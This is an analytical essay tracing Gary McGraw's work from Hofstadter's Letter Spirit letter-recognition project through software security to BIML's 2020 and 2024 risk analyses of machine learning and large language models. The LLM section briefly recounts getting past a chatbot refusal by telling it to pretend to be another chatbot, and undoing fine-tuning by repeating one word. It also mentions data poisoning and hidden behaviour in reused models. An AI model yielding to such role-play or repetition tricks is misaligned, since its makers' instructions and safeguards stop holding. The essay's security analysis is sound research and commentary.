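# Gary McGraw's work from Hofstadter's Letter Spirit to the security risks of machine learning

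## Letter Spirit: a program that recognises letters by their parts

Gary McGraw is an American computer scientist known mostly for his work on software security. He took a doctorate at Indiana University in 1995 under Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and the same year joined Reliable Software Technologies, a Virginia company later renamed Cigital. Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, bought Cigital in 2016. In 2019 McGraw co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a non-profit in Virginia that researches the security of machine-learning systems. He had returned to artificial intelligence after 23 years in security, and some of what he has said about it since draws on the program he wrote as a student.

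In a hand-written program, the programmer decides what the computer should look for, such as a tall stroke on the left of a "b", and anyone who reads the code can find that rule and change it. With a neural network, the programmer chooses only the number of simple units and how they are connected. Each connection carries a number called a weight. The network runs on labelled examples, and after each one a training procedure (usually backpropagation) adjusts the weights to bring the output a little closer to the right answer. Nobody writes a rule for "b", and whatever the network has learned about the letter is spread over many weights and is hard to read back out. Researchers in the early 1990s called the network approach connectionism and the hand-written one symbolic AI, and Hofstadter's group wanted something in between.

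### Letters on a grid

Hofstadter posed the problem around 1980, according to McGraw (1995) in *Letter Spirit (part one)*. A program is given one or more letters in some style and must design the rest of the lowercase alphabet to match. Hofstadter and McGraw (1993), in *Letter Spirit*, saw this as a way to study human creativity, with typefaces as the test case.

Letter Spirit left out the curves and tapering strokes of real typefaces because they take a great deal of programming and have little to do with concepts. Its letters, called gridletters, consist of short straight segments that join neighbouring points on a grid three points across and seven down. There are 56 possible segments: 14 horizontal, 18 vertical and 24 diagonal. Since each is either on or off, the grid allows 2^56 shapes, about 72 quadrillion, nearly all of them scribble. By 1993 people had designed some 600 complete alphabets,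 or gridfonts, and around 1,500 different "a"s.

The coarse grid makes recognition difficult. Hofstadter and McGraw show an "e" that becomes a "z" when it loses one segment, and then an "a" when it gains another. Two good "a"s, however, may have little in common on the grid.

In the project's name, "letter" refers to what all "a"s share, whatever the typeface, and "spirit" to what the "a", "b" and "c" of a single typeface share. Hofstadter and McGraw proposed handling both with roles. A role is the concept of a letter part, as distinct from any particular drawn shape, and it includes norms for how the part should look and some tolerance for variation. The same drawn "b" can be seen as a post on the left with an open bowl attached to it at two places, or as a post with a closed loop attached at one place. On this account, style lies in how a letter breaks the norms of its roles. A crossbar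 might sit too high, tilt or be missing, and a designer who wants a matching "b" has to break the norms of the "b" in an analogous way.

The full program was to have four agents. The Imaginer would propose ideas for a letter in terms of roles, without reference to the grid. The Drafter would turn the idea into segments, and the Examiner would decide which letter, if any, the result was. The Adjudicator would judge whether it fitted the emerging style. Hofstadter and McGraw describe an imagined run in which the seed is an "f" without a crossbar. The Imaginer proposes a "t" that also lacks a crossbar, the Drafter draws a bare vertical line, and the Examiner classifies it as an "l". So the Imaginer switches from "suppress the crossbar" to the neighbouring idea "underdo the crossbar", and the next attempt is a "t" with a bar one segment long.

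No program had done this when they wrote it. McGraw built one of the four agents, the Examiner, because he reasoned that a design program that cannot perceive its own output needs a person to do all the judging.

### How the Examiner reads a "b"

*Emergent Letter Perception* (McGraw and Hofstadter, 1996) describes the finished Examiner, also called the role model. It runs hundreds of small procedures called codelets, each of which does one thing, such as joining two segments or labelling a piece. McGraw counts sixteen types. The program draws the next codelet at random from a pool, favouring those with higher urgency scores. A codelet scores higher when its likely effect fits better with what is already there. Several readings of a shape therefore develop at once, and the promising ones develop faster. Melanie Mitchell, another of Hofstadter's students, had used the same design in Copycat,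 a program that solves analogy puzzles.

The program first breaks a shape into parts without using any knowledge of letters. Suppose the input is a plain "b", made of a vertical stroke of four segments with a box against its lower half. The box's other three sides have two segments each. Codelets put "glue" where segments meet, more where a line runs straight than where it turns a corner. The program then "shakes" the shape, breaking it at random, mostly at the weak joints. With luck, the long stroke stays whole and the box breaks at a corner.

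Other codelets attach labels to each part and score how well each label applies. The stroke might get "left-side", "straight", "skinny" and "tall". Those labels activate the role "left post", which occurs in "b", "h", "k" and sometimes "l". If a part activates no role strongly, the program breaks it up and regroups its segments. From this point, roles also influence how the program groups segments. If two sides of the box half-match the role of a bowl, the program can improve the match by reassigning a segment or two from a neighbouring part, without changing the drawing itself.

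Filled roles then activate whole letters. The post alone activates "h" and "k" as much as "b", so the program also checks how the roles relate to each other. A "b" closes at the bottom and an "h" does not, for example, and a letter loses activation if the drawing violates its relations. The program chooses the letter with the most activation if it is well ahead of the others, and otherwise rejects the shape as ambiguous. In borderline cases, chance decides which it does.

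Besides the answer "b", the program outputs the letter's parts, the role each part fills, and notes on the norms it breaks, such as a crossbar that is too short. This output is the program's representation of the letter, and a person can read it. The missing agents were supposed to design new letters from these notes.

### Do people read letters this way?

McGraw, Rehling and Goldstone (1994), in *Letter Perception*, tested the idea of roles on 35 people at Indiana University. Each person saw gridletters one at a time on a Macintosh screen and pressed a key to name each one as quickly and accurately as possible. The first 21 people saw 493 shapes and the last 14 saw 545, for 17,983 trials in all. Of these shapes, 389 were ordinary versions of the letters. The others came from six complete gridfonts, some very eccentric.

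People got 84.0% right overall. On the ordinary letters they scored 90.1% and took 1.46 seconds on average; on the gridfonts they scored 68.7% and took 2.80 seconds. They scored only 52.1% on one font, Bowtie.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. If people compared shapes segment by segment, they should most often confuse the letters that overlap most on the grid. Yet they confused "e" with "s" only 0.20% of the time and "c" with "o" 0.65%. They confused "u" with "v" in 16.3% of cases and "n" with "r" in about 4%, though neither pair is especially close on the grid. McGraw and colleagues explain the confusion of "n" with "r" by the letters' roles, since both have a stem with an arch coming off it and differ in how far down the arch reaches. They had correctly predicted that "n" and "r" would cause trouble and that "e" and "s" would not.

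The account is looser for "b" and "h", which also have nearly the same roles but which people rarely confused (1.30%). McGraw and colleagues say that people know the two letters are close and so pay special attention to whether the bottom is closed. That may be true, but then similar roles can explain both why people confuse two letters and why they don't, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against the theory.

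The claim that the number of segments does not explain how hard a letter is to recognise is also weakly supported. It rests on a correlation of 0.59 between segment count and response time, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). But the correlation is based on only seven averages, one for the ordinary letters and one for each font, and these are too few to rule out an effect of that size.

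### The rival programs

McGraw had worked with neural networks directly. *Gary McGraw's pre-Cigital publications from CRCC/FARG* lists a 1990 report on "Rapmaster", a recurrent network, written with Robert Montante and David Chalmers, now a well-known philosopher of mind. Recurrent networks feed their own activity back in, so they can handle patterns that unfold over time. In 1993, with Lisa Meeden and Doug Blank, McGraw used reinforcement (rewards for good behaviour instead of labelled answers) to train a network to steer a robot through a simple navigation task, and then looked for plan-like behaviour on a harder one. McGraw also worked with Sushil Louis and Richard Wyckoff on genetic algorithms, which find solutions by recombining pieces of earlier ones. The three built a system to explain these solutions, which often work without anyone being able to say why.

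So when the Examiner needed competition, networks were an obvious choice. McGraw and Drasin (1993), in *Recognition of Gridletters*, built three rivals:

- DumRec is hand-written. It compares a new shape with stored letters on a list of features, among them shared segments, angles, closed shapes and loose ends, and adds up a score using weights that the researchers set by hand.
- NetRec is a network with 56 inputs, one for each segment, and 26 outputs, one for each letter.
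- FnetRec is a network with help. Small networks, each trained to detect one feature that the researchers had picked (height, say, or the number of loose ends), feed their results into the main one.

All three were trained on the same letters and then tested on new ones. DumRec got 74.3% right, FnetRec 72.84% and NetRec 70.45%, according to Prasangsit's (1999) summary of the paper. DumRec got every "o" wrong. McGraw and Drasin had expected FnetRec to do much better than NetRec, because it had to use features that people considered important. They could not explain why the gain was only 2.4 points, or why networks above a certain size failed to learn at all.

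The best and worst scores differ by less than four points, so they give little reason to think a network is worse at naming letters. McGraw and Drasin's objection was about style. They argued that a half-designed font offers too few examples to train on, so a network would have to work by analogy, and no one had yet built a network that could. They concluded that designing gridfonts "will remain out of reach to connectionism" until someone did.

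Their evidence was a network called GridFont, which Grebert and colleagues had trained on five complete gridfonts plus 14 letters of a sixth. When it generated the other 12 letters, some were passable, some had odd extra jogs, and one was unrecognisable. Hofstadter and McGraw put this down to a lack of concepts: "If concepts were merely statistical beasts, this might work". McGraw later said much the same of language models. But the two had judged a whole approach largely on one small network trained on fewer than six alphabets.

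### The finished Examiner against people

The role model got its own test on 544 of the shapes from the human experiment. McGraw and Hofstadter report these results:

| Letters | People correct | Role model correct | Correlation of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 544 | 80.1% | 76.6% | 0.89 |
| 388 ordinary | 85.0% | 93.8% | 0.95 |
| 156 from gridfonts | 65.4% | 51.4% | 0.73 |

The percentages are averages over the 26 letter categories, and the figures for people are lower than in the 1994 paper. The program scored almost nine points higher than people on ordinary letters but 14 points lower on stylised ones. This is the opposite of what a model promoted for its flexibility with strange letters should show. McGraw and Hofstadter also ran the program at least ten times on each of 88 "a"s. It recognised some every time and others never, though most of the failures were "a"s at the very edge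 of the category.

They put more weight on the last column. For each shape, they recorded how often people and the program gave each of the 26 possible answers, then correlated the two sets of frequencies. The correlation is meant to show whether the program errs as people do, but it also includes correct answers, so a recogniser that never made a mistake would still correlate well with people who are right four times out of five. The 0.73 on the gridfonts is more informative because errors are common there, and it is a respectable but not striking correlation.

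Comparing the role-based model with two rival programs, DumRec and NetRec, avoids some of these problems. McGraw ran all three on the same gridletters and found that the role-based model's answers tracked people's strongly and consistently, while the rivals' errors seemed to come from template matching and low-level features. This is the best evidence in the thesis that roles add something. However, McGraw built both rivals himself and called them rudimentary, so the result does not extend to networks in general.

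### What was left to build

In 1995 Letter Spirit could recognise many letters but could not design any. The Imaginer, the Drafter and the judge of style (which the thesis renames the Abstractor) existed only as plans, and McGraw did not stay to build them. By 1996 he was publishing on how to test websites and Java applets.

John Rehling, who had worked on the 1994 experiment, took over the design half. His doctoral thesis (Rehling, 2001) extended the project with a program that takes a few seed letters and draws the rest of the alphabet. The program repeatedly picks a letter, has the Drafter draw a version, has the Examiner and the Adjudicator assess it, and revises it. It does not include the Imaginer, a planned agent that would rethink a letter at the level of its roles.

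## From software security to the 2020 analysis of machine-learning systems

McGraw says in McGraw and Farrow's *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024) that he knew nothing about security when he joined Reliable Software Technologies in 1995. The company had a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to find buffer overflows automatically, and he learned on the job.

A buffer is a stretch of memory set aside for a piece of data, such as a name that a user types in. In the C programming language, the function "gets" copies incoming text into a buffer without checking its length. If the buffer holds 100 characters and an attacker sends 150, the extra 50 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That could be the list of people with access to the system, and a skilled attacker can also use the overflow to run their own code on the machine.

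### Reading code without running it

The team began with dynamic analysis, which observes a program as it runs, and moved on to static analysis, in which a tool examines the source code without running it. An early result was *ITS4*, a paper McGraw wrote with Viega, Bloch and a fourth author. It described a scanner for C and C++ that they released in 2000. Until then they had audited code by using grep, a text-search command, to find the names of dangerous functions. This produced far too many false alarms. One version of the program ssh contained 134 calls to a risky function called "sprintf", and an experienced auditor could dismiss 80 of them almost at a glance. People who have to work through such lists stop looking closely, which the team called the "get done, go home" phenomenon.

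ITS4 splits the code into words and symbols, compares them with a database of risky functions, and uses the context to judge how serious each case is. For example, it rates copying a fixed, very short piece of text as low risk. Because the tool doesn't work out the program's full structure, it often can't determine whether a piece of text will fit its buffer. But this simpler approach makes it fast (about 9,000 lines a second on a 1990s Pentium) and lets it cover code that a compiler would skip in a given configuration, which was 27.54% of the lines in the Apache web server.

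McGraw told Farrow that static analysis of code came directly out of the DARPA grants and later became Fortify, a commercial scanner. He may be right about Fortify, but his claim about the origin of static analysis is too strong, since Viega and colleagues themselves compare ITS4 with older static tools.

### The case against penetrate and patch

In the 1990s, companies that took security seriously hired a "tiger team" to break into a finished product, then fixed whatever hole the team found. McGraw (1997), in *Testing for security during development*, called this approach "penetrate and patch" and wanted to scrap it. Fixing one hole gives little idea of how many are left, and a product already on sale is expensive to redesign. He proposed borrowing methods from software safety and analysing the code during development.

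Scanning code also has a limit, because some faults are in the design. A web shop might encrypt a password on its way to the web server, then pass it unprotected to the machines behind it. Every line of code could be correct and the design would still be bad. McGraw's *Architectural Risk Analysis* (2006), a chapter of his book *Software Security*, calls such faults flaws, as opposed to bugs, and attributes half of all security problems to them.

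Architectural risk analysis (ARA) is a way to look for flaws. Analysts first draw the whole system on one page, as boxes and arrows. They check the design against known attacks, look for places where the people involved disagree about how it works, and examine the weaknesses of any outside software it relies on. Next they estimate how likely each problem is and how much damage it would do, and rank the problems using the formula risk = probability × impact. McGraw advises against false precision and prefers to sort probabilities into high, medium and low. Finally, the analysts recommend countermeasures.

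### Back to machine learning

McGraw resigned from Synopsys in January 2019 and founded BIML with three associates the same month. He told Farrow he had wondered what had happened in machine learning over 30 years: "How can people claim so much progress? What's changed?" The group started reading research papers and decided that the people building deep neural networks knew nothing about security.

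That account dates from five years later. In June 2019, McGraw gave a more practical reason in The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security*, saying that 20 years of software security had produced lessons that machine learning could use. The two reasons are compatible. In *Expert Insights*, a 2020 article for the security news site Dark Reading, he wrote that what had changed in machine learning was mostly faster processors and larger datasets, with no particular scientific breakthrough.

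Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave BIML $150,000 to classify known attacks on machine learning, carry out an ARA, and explore "a hypothesis of representation and machine learning risk".

### Nine components and 78 risks

McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* in January 2020. It begins by comparing machine learning with software security in the 1990s, when researchers were publishing one spectacular attack after another, the press was covering each breathlessly, and hardly anyone was working on the designs that made the attacks possible.

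An ARA needs a system to analyse, but machine-learning systems vary widely. The four authors therefore drew a generic one with nine components and showed how a real system, Google's neural translation model, fits it. The table shows their example and the number of risks they found in each component.

| Component | In Google's translation model | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Google's own text collections, including Wikipedia articles and news sites | 13 |
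| 2. Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences in two languages and cutting words into smaller pieces | 8 |
| 3. Datasets | A training set and a test set | 7 |
| 4. Learning algorithm | One recurrent network to encode the sentence and another to decode it, plus an "attention" module | 11 |
| 5. Evaluation | Training until the model's scores on a standard measure of translation quality settle | 7 |
| 6. Inputs | Sentences in the source language | 5 |
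| 7. Model | Millions of learned parameters, plus settings chosen by engineers | 5 |
| 8. Inference algorithm | The Google Translate interface | 5 |
| 9. Outputs | Sentences in the target language | 7 |
| System-wide | Risks that arise between or across components | 10 |

The components account for 68 risks, so the stated total of 78 includes the ten system-wide ones. *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, a set of slides by McGraw (2021), gives the same counts. The report has 79 headings, however, because two risks under the inference algorithm share the number 3.

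From the full list, McGraw and colleagues picked a top ten:

1. Adversarial examples: an attacker alters an input slightly so that the system gets it wrong, as when a classifier takes a doctored stop sign for a speed-limit sign.
2. Data poisoning: an attacker tampers with the training data.
3. Online system manipulation: some systems go on learning while in use, and an attacker can gradually retrain them through what they type in.
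4. Transfer learning attack: engineers build on somebody else's trained model, which turns out to contain hidden behaviour or to be unsuitable.
5. Data confidentiality: somebody extracts sensitive training data from the finished model.
6. Data trustworthiness: the data come from unreliable sources or faulty sensors.
7. Reproducibility: nobody can repeat a published result, so mistakes in it go unnoticed.
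8. Overfitting: the model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.
9. Encoding integrity: the way engineers select or prepare the data misleads the model. If all the dog photos are sharp stock images and the cats are Facebook memes, a model that sees the camera data may learn to sort by that.
10. Output integrity: an attacker gets between the system and its users and changes the answers.

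Some of these risks are deliberate attacks, and others are design flaws, which arise "when engineers with good intentions screw things up". McGraw and colleagues don't sort the ten this way, but the first five and the last mostly involve an attacker, while reproducibility, overfitting and encoding don't need one. Untrustworthy data could be either. A design flaw can also make an attack easier. For example, a model that has memorised its training examples is easier to fool, because an adversarial input only has to lie a short distance from one of them. This is why McGraw and colleagues, who think a fragile system can't be secure, devote so much of a security report to bad engineering.

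They treat known attacks separately. An attacker can manipulate a system or extract information from it, and can target the training data, the inputs or the model, which makes six kinds of attack. For example, an attacker could extract details of a patient's medical record from the drug dose that a model recommends. A single attack may exploit several of the 78 risks.

### One risk and its control

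Each risk is labeled with its component, a number and a short name. For example, [raw:8:looping] is the eighth risk under raw data, and concerns model output that ends up as input to the same model.

Suppose a translation program learns from web pages that exist in both English and Spanish. A site owner runs an English page through the program and posts the result. When the developers next collect data from the web, they treat that page as a human translation, and the next version of the program learns the old version's mistakes even though nobody has attacked it.

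McGraw and colleagues say that Google Translate had this problem in its early days. They call the story a rumour when they describe the risk, but say it "once happened" when they describe the control. They cite no source in either place.

The control is to "look for loops in data streams and avoid them". BIML adds that a loop can form without anyone noticing if a system takes data from public sources and also publishes its output. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't address the hard part, how an engineer with millions of web pages can tell which ones a machine wrote. The risk appears again under inputs and outputs, without its own control in either place. BIML later renamed the risk recursive pollution and put it first in its 2024 list.

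The report generally offers few controls. Its lists contain some general advice, but by my count only 18 of the 78 risks have a control of their own, and the outputs and system-wide sections have none. McGraw defended this emphasis on risks in Dark Reading's news story on the release, *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*: "Identifying the risks is more than half the battle".

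### Why data rank above the algorithm

McGraw and colleagues "go out on a limb" and call data the most important thing in securing a machine-learning system. Because such a system learns from examples, an attacker can change what it does without touching its code, and many of the examples come from public sources that anyone can write to. An attacker who reaches the data before training starts can compromise the system, however well the company guards the finished product. McGraw and colleagues compare data to money, which robbers prefer to steal from convenience stores because banks are better protected, and advise engineers to find the places in their own systems where data is least protected.

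Data also stay in the model after training. Someone who queries a medical model cleverly enough may be able to extract patient information. If a person has a legal right to have their data deleted, the company may have to retrain the model from scratch, which is often too expensive.

These are good reasons to worry about data, but they don't show how much of the risk comes from data. In *Expert Insights*, McGraw put the share at "60% or more" and gave no calculation. Raw data, assembly, datasets and inputs account for 33 of the 78 entries in the list of risks, or 42%, but counting entries doesn't measure how serious they are.

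### The old concern with representation

McGraw and colleagues don't mention Letter Spirit in their list of 78 risks, but they use some of its vocabulary. Under datasets, they write that "robust representations result in fluid categorization behavior", as well as good generalisation and resistance to adversarial inputs. Hofstadter's group used "fluid" to describe concepts that stretch to fit odd cases, and the word is in the title of McGraw's thesis. Melanie Mitchell and Doug Blank, both from McGraw's student years, commented on drafts of the report.

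Another example is a model that sorts texts by topic. If it is trained on a lot of English and very little Spanish, it puts all the Spanish texts into one topic, whatever they are about, because its representation of Spanish is too poor to make finer distinctions.

Another entry, listed under the model, departs further from McGraw's earlier work. In 1993 he and Hofstadter criticised a neural network for having no concepts. In 2020 McGraw and his co-authors write that a model which generalises well builds up "a somewhat fluid representation", and that this makes machine learning attractive compared with brittle symbolic AI. They say it is difficult to know how much fluidity is too much. The Examiner had the same difficulty with strange "a"s, since a category loose enough to include them all would also include shapes that aren't "a"s.

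However, the claim about robust representations is hard to test, because a trained network has no readable output like the Examiner's list of parts and roles. The report twice lists inscrutability as a risk. Without an independent way to measure robustness, the claim comes close to defining a robust representation as one that lets the model generalise and resist attack. In 2024 McGraw told Farrow that the field badly needed a science of representation, and that BIML had ideas but nothing "we're willing to stand behind yet".

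### How far to trust the ranking

The 2020 report is incomplete by the standard of McGraw's own 2006 chapter. It gives no probability for any of the 78 risks, not even high, medium or low, and no estimate of losses. The top ten rests on the judgement of four people. These omissions are partly excusable, because a generic system has no owner and so no business to damage, and the authors say that each real design deserves its own analysis. But a ranking implies that somebody has compared the risks. The authors rank adversarial examples first, even though they complain that this problem has crowded out all the others, and they don't explain why it outranks poisoning if data matter most.

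Adam Shostack specialises in this sort of analysis, which is commonly called threat modelling. In *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he welcomed the report as an important step but made the more practical complaint that the list was hard to use. He couldn't tell which problems belonged under data confidentiality and which under data storage. Some entries describe what an attacker could do, others what could go wrong, and others the consequences, such as legal trouble. A few names are odd, such as "trustworthiness" for tampering with input data.

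Shostack also made the easy mistake of counting the ten system-wide risks as an addition to the 78. He compared the list with STRIDE, a set of six attack categories from Microsoft that engineers use as prompts when discussing a design. BIML's list seemed to him more like a library, "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", although he thought someone could build a tool from it. He pointed out that BIML could test the list's usability by watching the intended readers try to use it.

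Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that, for most companies, many attacks on models are too unlikely to justify building robust models, which are hard for an attacker to fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Their cost model compares the two losses. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. If an attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake, the two models break even when z = A × p. For a model that is right 95% of the time and faces attacks in 1% of cases, the robust version can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, even before the extra cost of training. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may cost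 far more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs ten times as much, the break-even loss rises to almost nine points.

They say that attacks that fool a deployed model with altered inputs are realistic, and that extracting private data is possible, though existing techniques can solve this problem. They consider poisoning unrealistic, with a probability close to zero. In most of their eight case studies, cheaper measures outside the model would have been enough, such as restricting who can use it or spot-checking its answers. One exception was an antivirus product that anyone could buy and take apart.

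The second half of BIML's report, which adapts ten general security principles to machine learning, contains a partial reply. McGraw and colleagues write that nobody can protect against every attack, and that engineers may stop once the remaining risk is acceptable for the business. So they aren't asking every company to use a robust model, and some of their advice, such as protecting data cryptographically, is close to what Raff and colleagues recommend. Overfitting and feedback loops can also occur without an attacker, so the rarity of attacks is no reason to ignore them. But an engineer can't tell when the remaining risk is acceptable without some idea of how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do, and the report doesn't estimate either.

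The two groups flatly disagree about poisoning, which BIML ranks second. Neither had measured how often it happens, and Raff and colleagues say that the probabilities they use are partly their own judgement. They also left out cases in which people did the work by hand. This excluded Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016, although they describe it as poisoned.

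## The 2024 analysis of large language models

BIML's 2020 report covered machine learning in general. On 24 January 2024, McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett followed it with *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, about the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. A large language model (LLM) generates text by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next and adding it.

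The four adapted the generic diagram of 2020 to an LLM. When they did, McGraw said in Decipher's *Q&A*, "four of the components just got put in a black box". The 2020 report had advised engineers who collect their own data and train their own model. Hardly anyone who uses an LLM does this. Most rent or download a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and build an application on top. By then the model's maker has chosen the training data, decided how to divide it and judged when the model was good enough. The application's builders accept those decisions, usually without knowing what they were.

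The new list has 81 risks. McGraw and his co-authors place 23 of them inside the foundation model, where the customer cannot see or manage them, and consider these 23 the biggest challenge in using LLMs securely. They also pick a top ten from the full list. On its *BIML Results* page, BIML calls the analysis a baseline and says that anyone securing a real application must still study that application's design.

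### Three rounds of learning

McGraw told Farrow that an LLM learns in three stages, all of them inside the black box.

First, the developer trains a network on an enormous amount of text scraped from the internet. Nobody has to label this text, because the next word in each passage serves as the right answer. BIML calls this training auto-association. The network learns which words tend to go together, whether or not the passage is true.

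The second stage is fine-tuning. People give the model inputs paired with the outputs they want, and further training adjusts the weights from the first stage. Fine-tuning requires what McGraw calls an oracle, somebody who decides what a good answer is.

In the third stage, the maker writes its own prompts, such as standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. These change the context in which the model makes its predictions, and so which parts of what it has learned influence those predictions, but they don't alter the weights.

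Suppose a hospital builds an assistant for patients on a rented model. The text scraped to train it may include bad advice about doses from a forum, and the hospital can't check. The hospital also doesn't know which answers the maker's staff rewarded during fine-tuning, and it may never see the maker's standing instructions to the model. It can train the model further on its own leaflets, but McGraw argues in Ajao's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* that such steps only hide the built-in risks. That is plausible here, because the assistant would do well on the questions the leaflets cover, which the hospital is most likely to test, while the forum's advice could still appear in its answers to other questions.

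### From looping to recursive pollution

The top two risks in the 2024 list, recursive pollution and data debt, can arise without an attacker, unlike adversarial examples, which ranked first in 2020. McGraw and Farrow also discuss five other risks from the 2024 top ten: improper use, prompt manipulation, poison in the data, data ownership and encoding integrity.

Recursive pollution developed from [raw:8:looping], the 2020 entry about a model whose output becomes its own training data. In a 2023 column, reposted as CISO2CISO's *Expert Insight*, BIML quotes that entry and asks what will happen once AI models have written most of the easily scraped text.

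In the 2024 version, the output no longer has to return to the model that produced it. In the story about its translation program, Google both published the translations and collected them, so it could in principle find the loop and break it. A company that scrapes the web today also collects text from its competitors' models, and it has no record of what those models produced.

McGraw explains the damage with two analogies. The first is the feedback between a guitar and an amplifier. A model produces a confident but false statement, people post it, and the error then appears in more places in the next model's training data than it did in the last one's. The second is a bell curve that loses its tails. A model favours what is common in its data, so each round of training on model output leaves less of what is rare. McGraw told Decipher that the losses include the things medical experts argue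 about.

These are different kinds of harm. If two in every 100 articles about a disease discuss an unusual form of it, a model might mention that form in only one of every 100 articles it writes. If the model's articles replace the originals in the next training set, the next model may mention it even less often. Every sentence in those articles could be true, so filtering out false statements would not help. How fast this happens depends on how much human writing remains in the training data. McGraw credits the mathematics to Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. One of them, Nicolas Papernot, describes the same drift towards likely cases in the University of Toronto's *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to ‘model collapse,’ researchers warn*.

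### Debt, prompts and money

Data debt builds up because the training set is too big for anyone to check. The model's maker saves the expense of cleaning the data, and its customers have to deal with the flaws that remain. *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), BIML's press release for the report, describes data "full of poison, garbage, nonsense, and noise", much of it hard or impossible to remove. McGraw gave Decipher a milder account, saying that there was some such material but not much.

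Cleaning also requires deciding what is right, which isn't an engineering question. McGraw told Decipher that somebody would have to decide that for a model to have no "wrongness" in it, and he expected fights over it.

Prompt manipulation is closer to McGraw's old subject. Like a buffer overflow, it lets outside input take control of the system. An LLM receives both the maker's instructions and the user's message as text, and a user can write text that overrides the instructions. McGraw told Farrow that ChatGPT refused to talk like a pirate until he told it to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot. He also said that entering the word "poem" a thousand times could undo the fine-tuning and return the model to something close to the plain predictor from the first stage of training. He doubts that testers can make a model secure by searching for such prompts, for much the same reason that he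 rejected penetrate and patch.

Reproducibility was already in the top ten in 2020, but LLMs have made it a problem of cost. To test whether cleaner data make a model safer, a researcher would have to train two models that differ only in their data, and McGraw put the price of one at over $100 million. Few organisations can afford the comparison, and he thinks the ones with enough money lost interest once they had something that worked. Experiments on small models are much cheaper, but McGraw thinks that "things got interesting" somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, and nobody knows where, so the results may not apply to larger models.

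The same secrecy affects McGraw's own figures. In the conversation with Farrow, 1.4 trillion appears as both the number of parameters (weights) in GPT-4 and the number of data points it learned from. McGraw told Decipher that today's LLMs have 1.7 trillion connections and learn from 14 trillion examples. OpenAI had stopped publishing such numbers, and McGraw said he got his by "fishing around a lot".

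In 2020, the concern about encoding integrity was that engineers would prepare the data in a misleading way. An LLM, however, does most of its own encoding as it learns, and McGraw expects the representations it builds to be "nonhuman in very interesting ways". This is nearly the reverse of Letter Spirit, where he chose the roles himself and then tested whether people read letters in a similar way.

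### Fencing off the data

A company that distrusts the black box could build its own model if it had the money and the data. *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* (McGraw, Geer and Figueroa, 2024), published on the legal site Lawfare in July, argues that the data are getting harder to obtain. Co-author Dan Geer is a veteran security researcher.

They first argue that an LLM's quality comes more from its data than from its code. The best models need trillions or tens of trillions of data points, and the three cite a projection by Pablo Villalobos and others that models will run out of new public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Large technology companies shared their data collections freely until ChatGPT's success. Platforms such as X then began to restrict access to their users' posts, and publishers such as the *New York Times* want payment for text already used to train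 models.

McGraw and his two co-authors call the result data feudalism. A few companies hold the data as lords held land, and everyone else works on their terms, including the people whose posts and articles made the data valuable. Recursive pollution strengthens the companies that collected data early because, the three say, only collections scraped by 2021 are free of other models' output.

The comparison with land is imperfect because two companies can train on the same book, unlike farming the same field, and a fence put up today doesn't take back the copies that others have already made. McGraw also agreed with Farrow that the fences might do some good by keeping model output from flowing between companies. But the comparison is fair for a newcomer, who can't scrape the web of 2021 or afford to buy what the platforms now sell.

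McGraw and colleagues recommend smaller, specialised models. Pathologists have had good results with carefully chosen data, and social scientists have found fine-tuned models more reliable than general ones for categorising their material. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with what McGraw told Farrow, that "data puddles don't work" and that every legal case in Virginia's history would be far too little to train an LLM. A small community can fine-tune a large model, but the result inherits the large model's opacity. The recommendation therefore works best when the base model is open too. The article's best example is OLMo, a project that released its data and tools as well as its models so that outsiders could study every step.

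### The case for regulation

BIML wants governments to regulate foundation models first and the ways people use them second. McGraw and his co-authors call it "folly" to control use without controlling design, in a passage quoted in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024). They make a suggestion to regulators for each of the 23 black-box risks, whereas the few controls in the 2020 report were for engineers.

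The report's main demand is that makers disclose what went into a model and how they fine-tuned it. McGraw compares this disclosure to the label on a can of food. A buyer could then ask why the maker had used Reddit, or 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. According to the report's abstract, customers currently have no useful measures for comparing models.

McGraw admitted to Farrow that calling for regulation was "a little bit odd" coming from him, and it is the clearest documented change in his views. For two decades he had mostly told developers and companies how to do better work. The 2023 column, which is probably his although the repost names no author, dismisses a pause in machine-learning research as "just silly" and directs readers to start-ups that sell security for such systems, but doesn't ask for any new law. By the following January, in Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real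 Answer Has to be Regulation’*, McGraw was saying that the companies were so big that only regulation would work. He had stopped expecting the market to solve the problem, although opposing a pause is consistent with favouring disclosure.

His method helps to explain why. An architectural risk analysis starts with drawing the whole system, which a customer can't do without knowing how the vendor built the model. A large customer might demand the details in its contract, as companies sometimes do with other suppliers. Most customers don't have that leverage over Google or OpenAI, so a legal duty to disclose may be their only way to get the information.

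But BIML wants more than disclosure. McGraw told Decipher that he wanted some control over which data the makers use, and in its report BIML calls for holding makers accountable for the risks they create. These measures would require someone to decide which data are acceptable and how much harm is too much. A disclosure rule is much easier to write because it requires neither decision.

### What a label can and can't do

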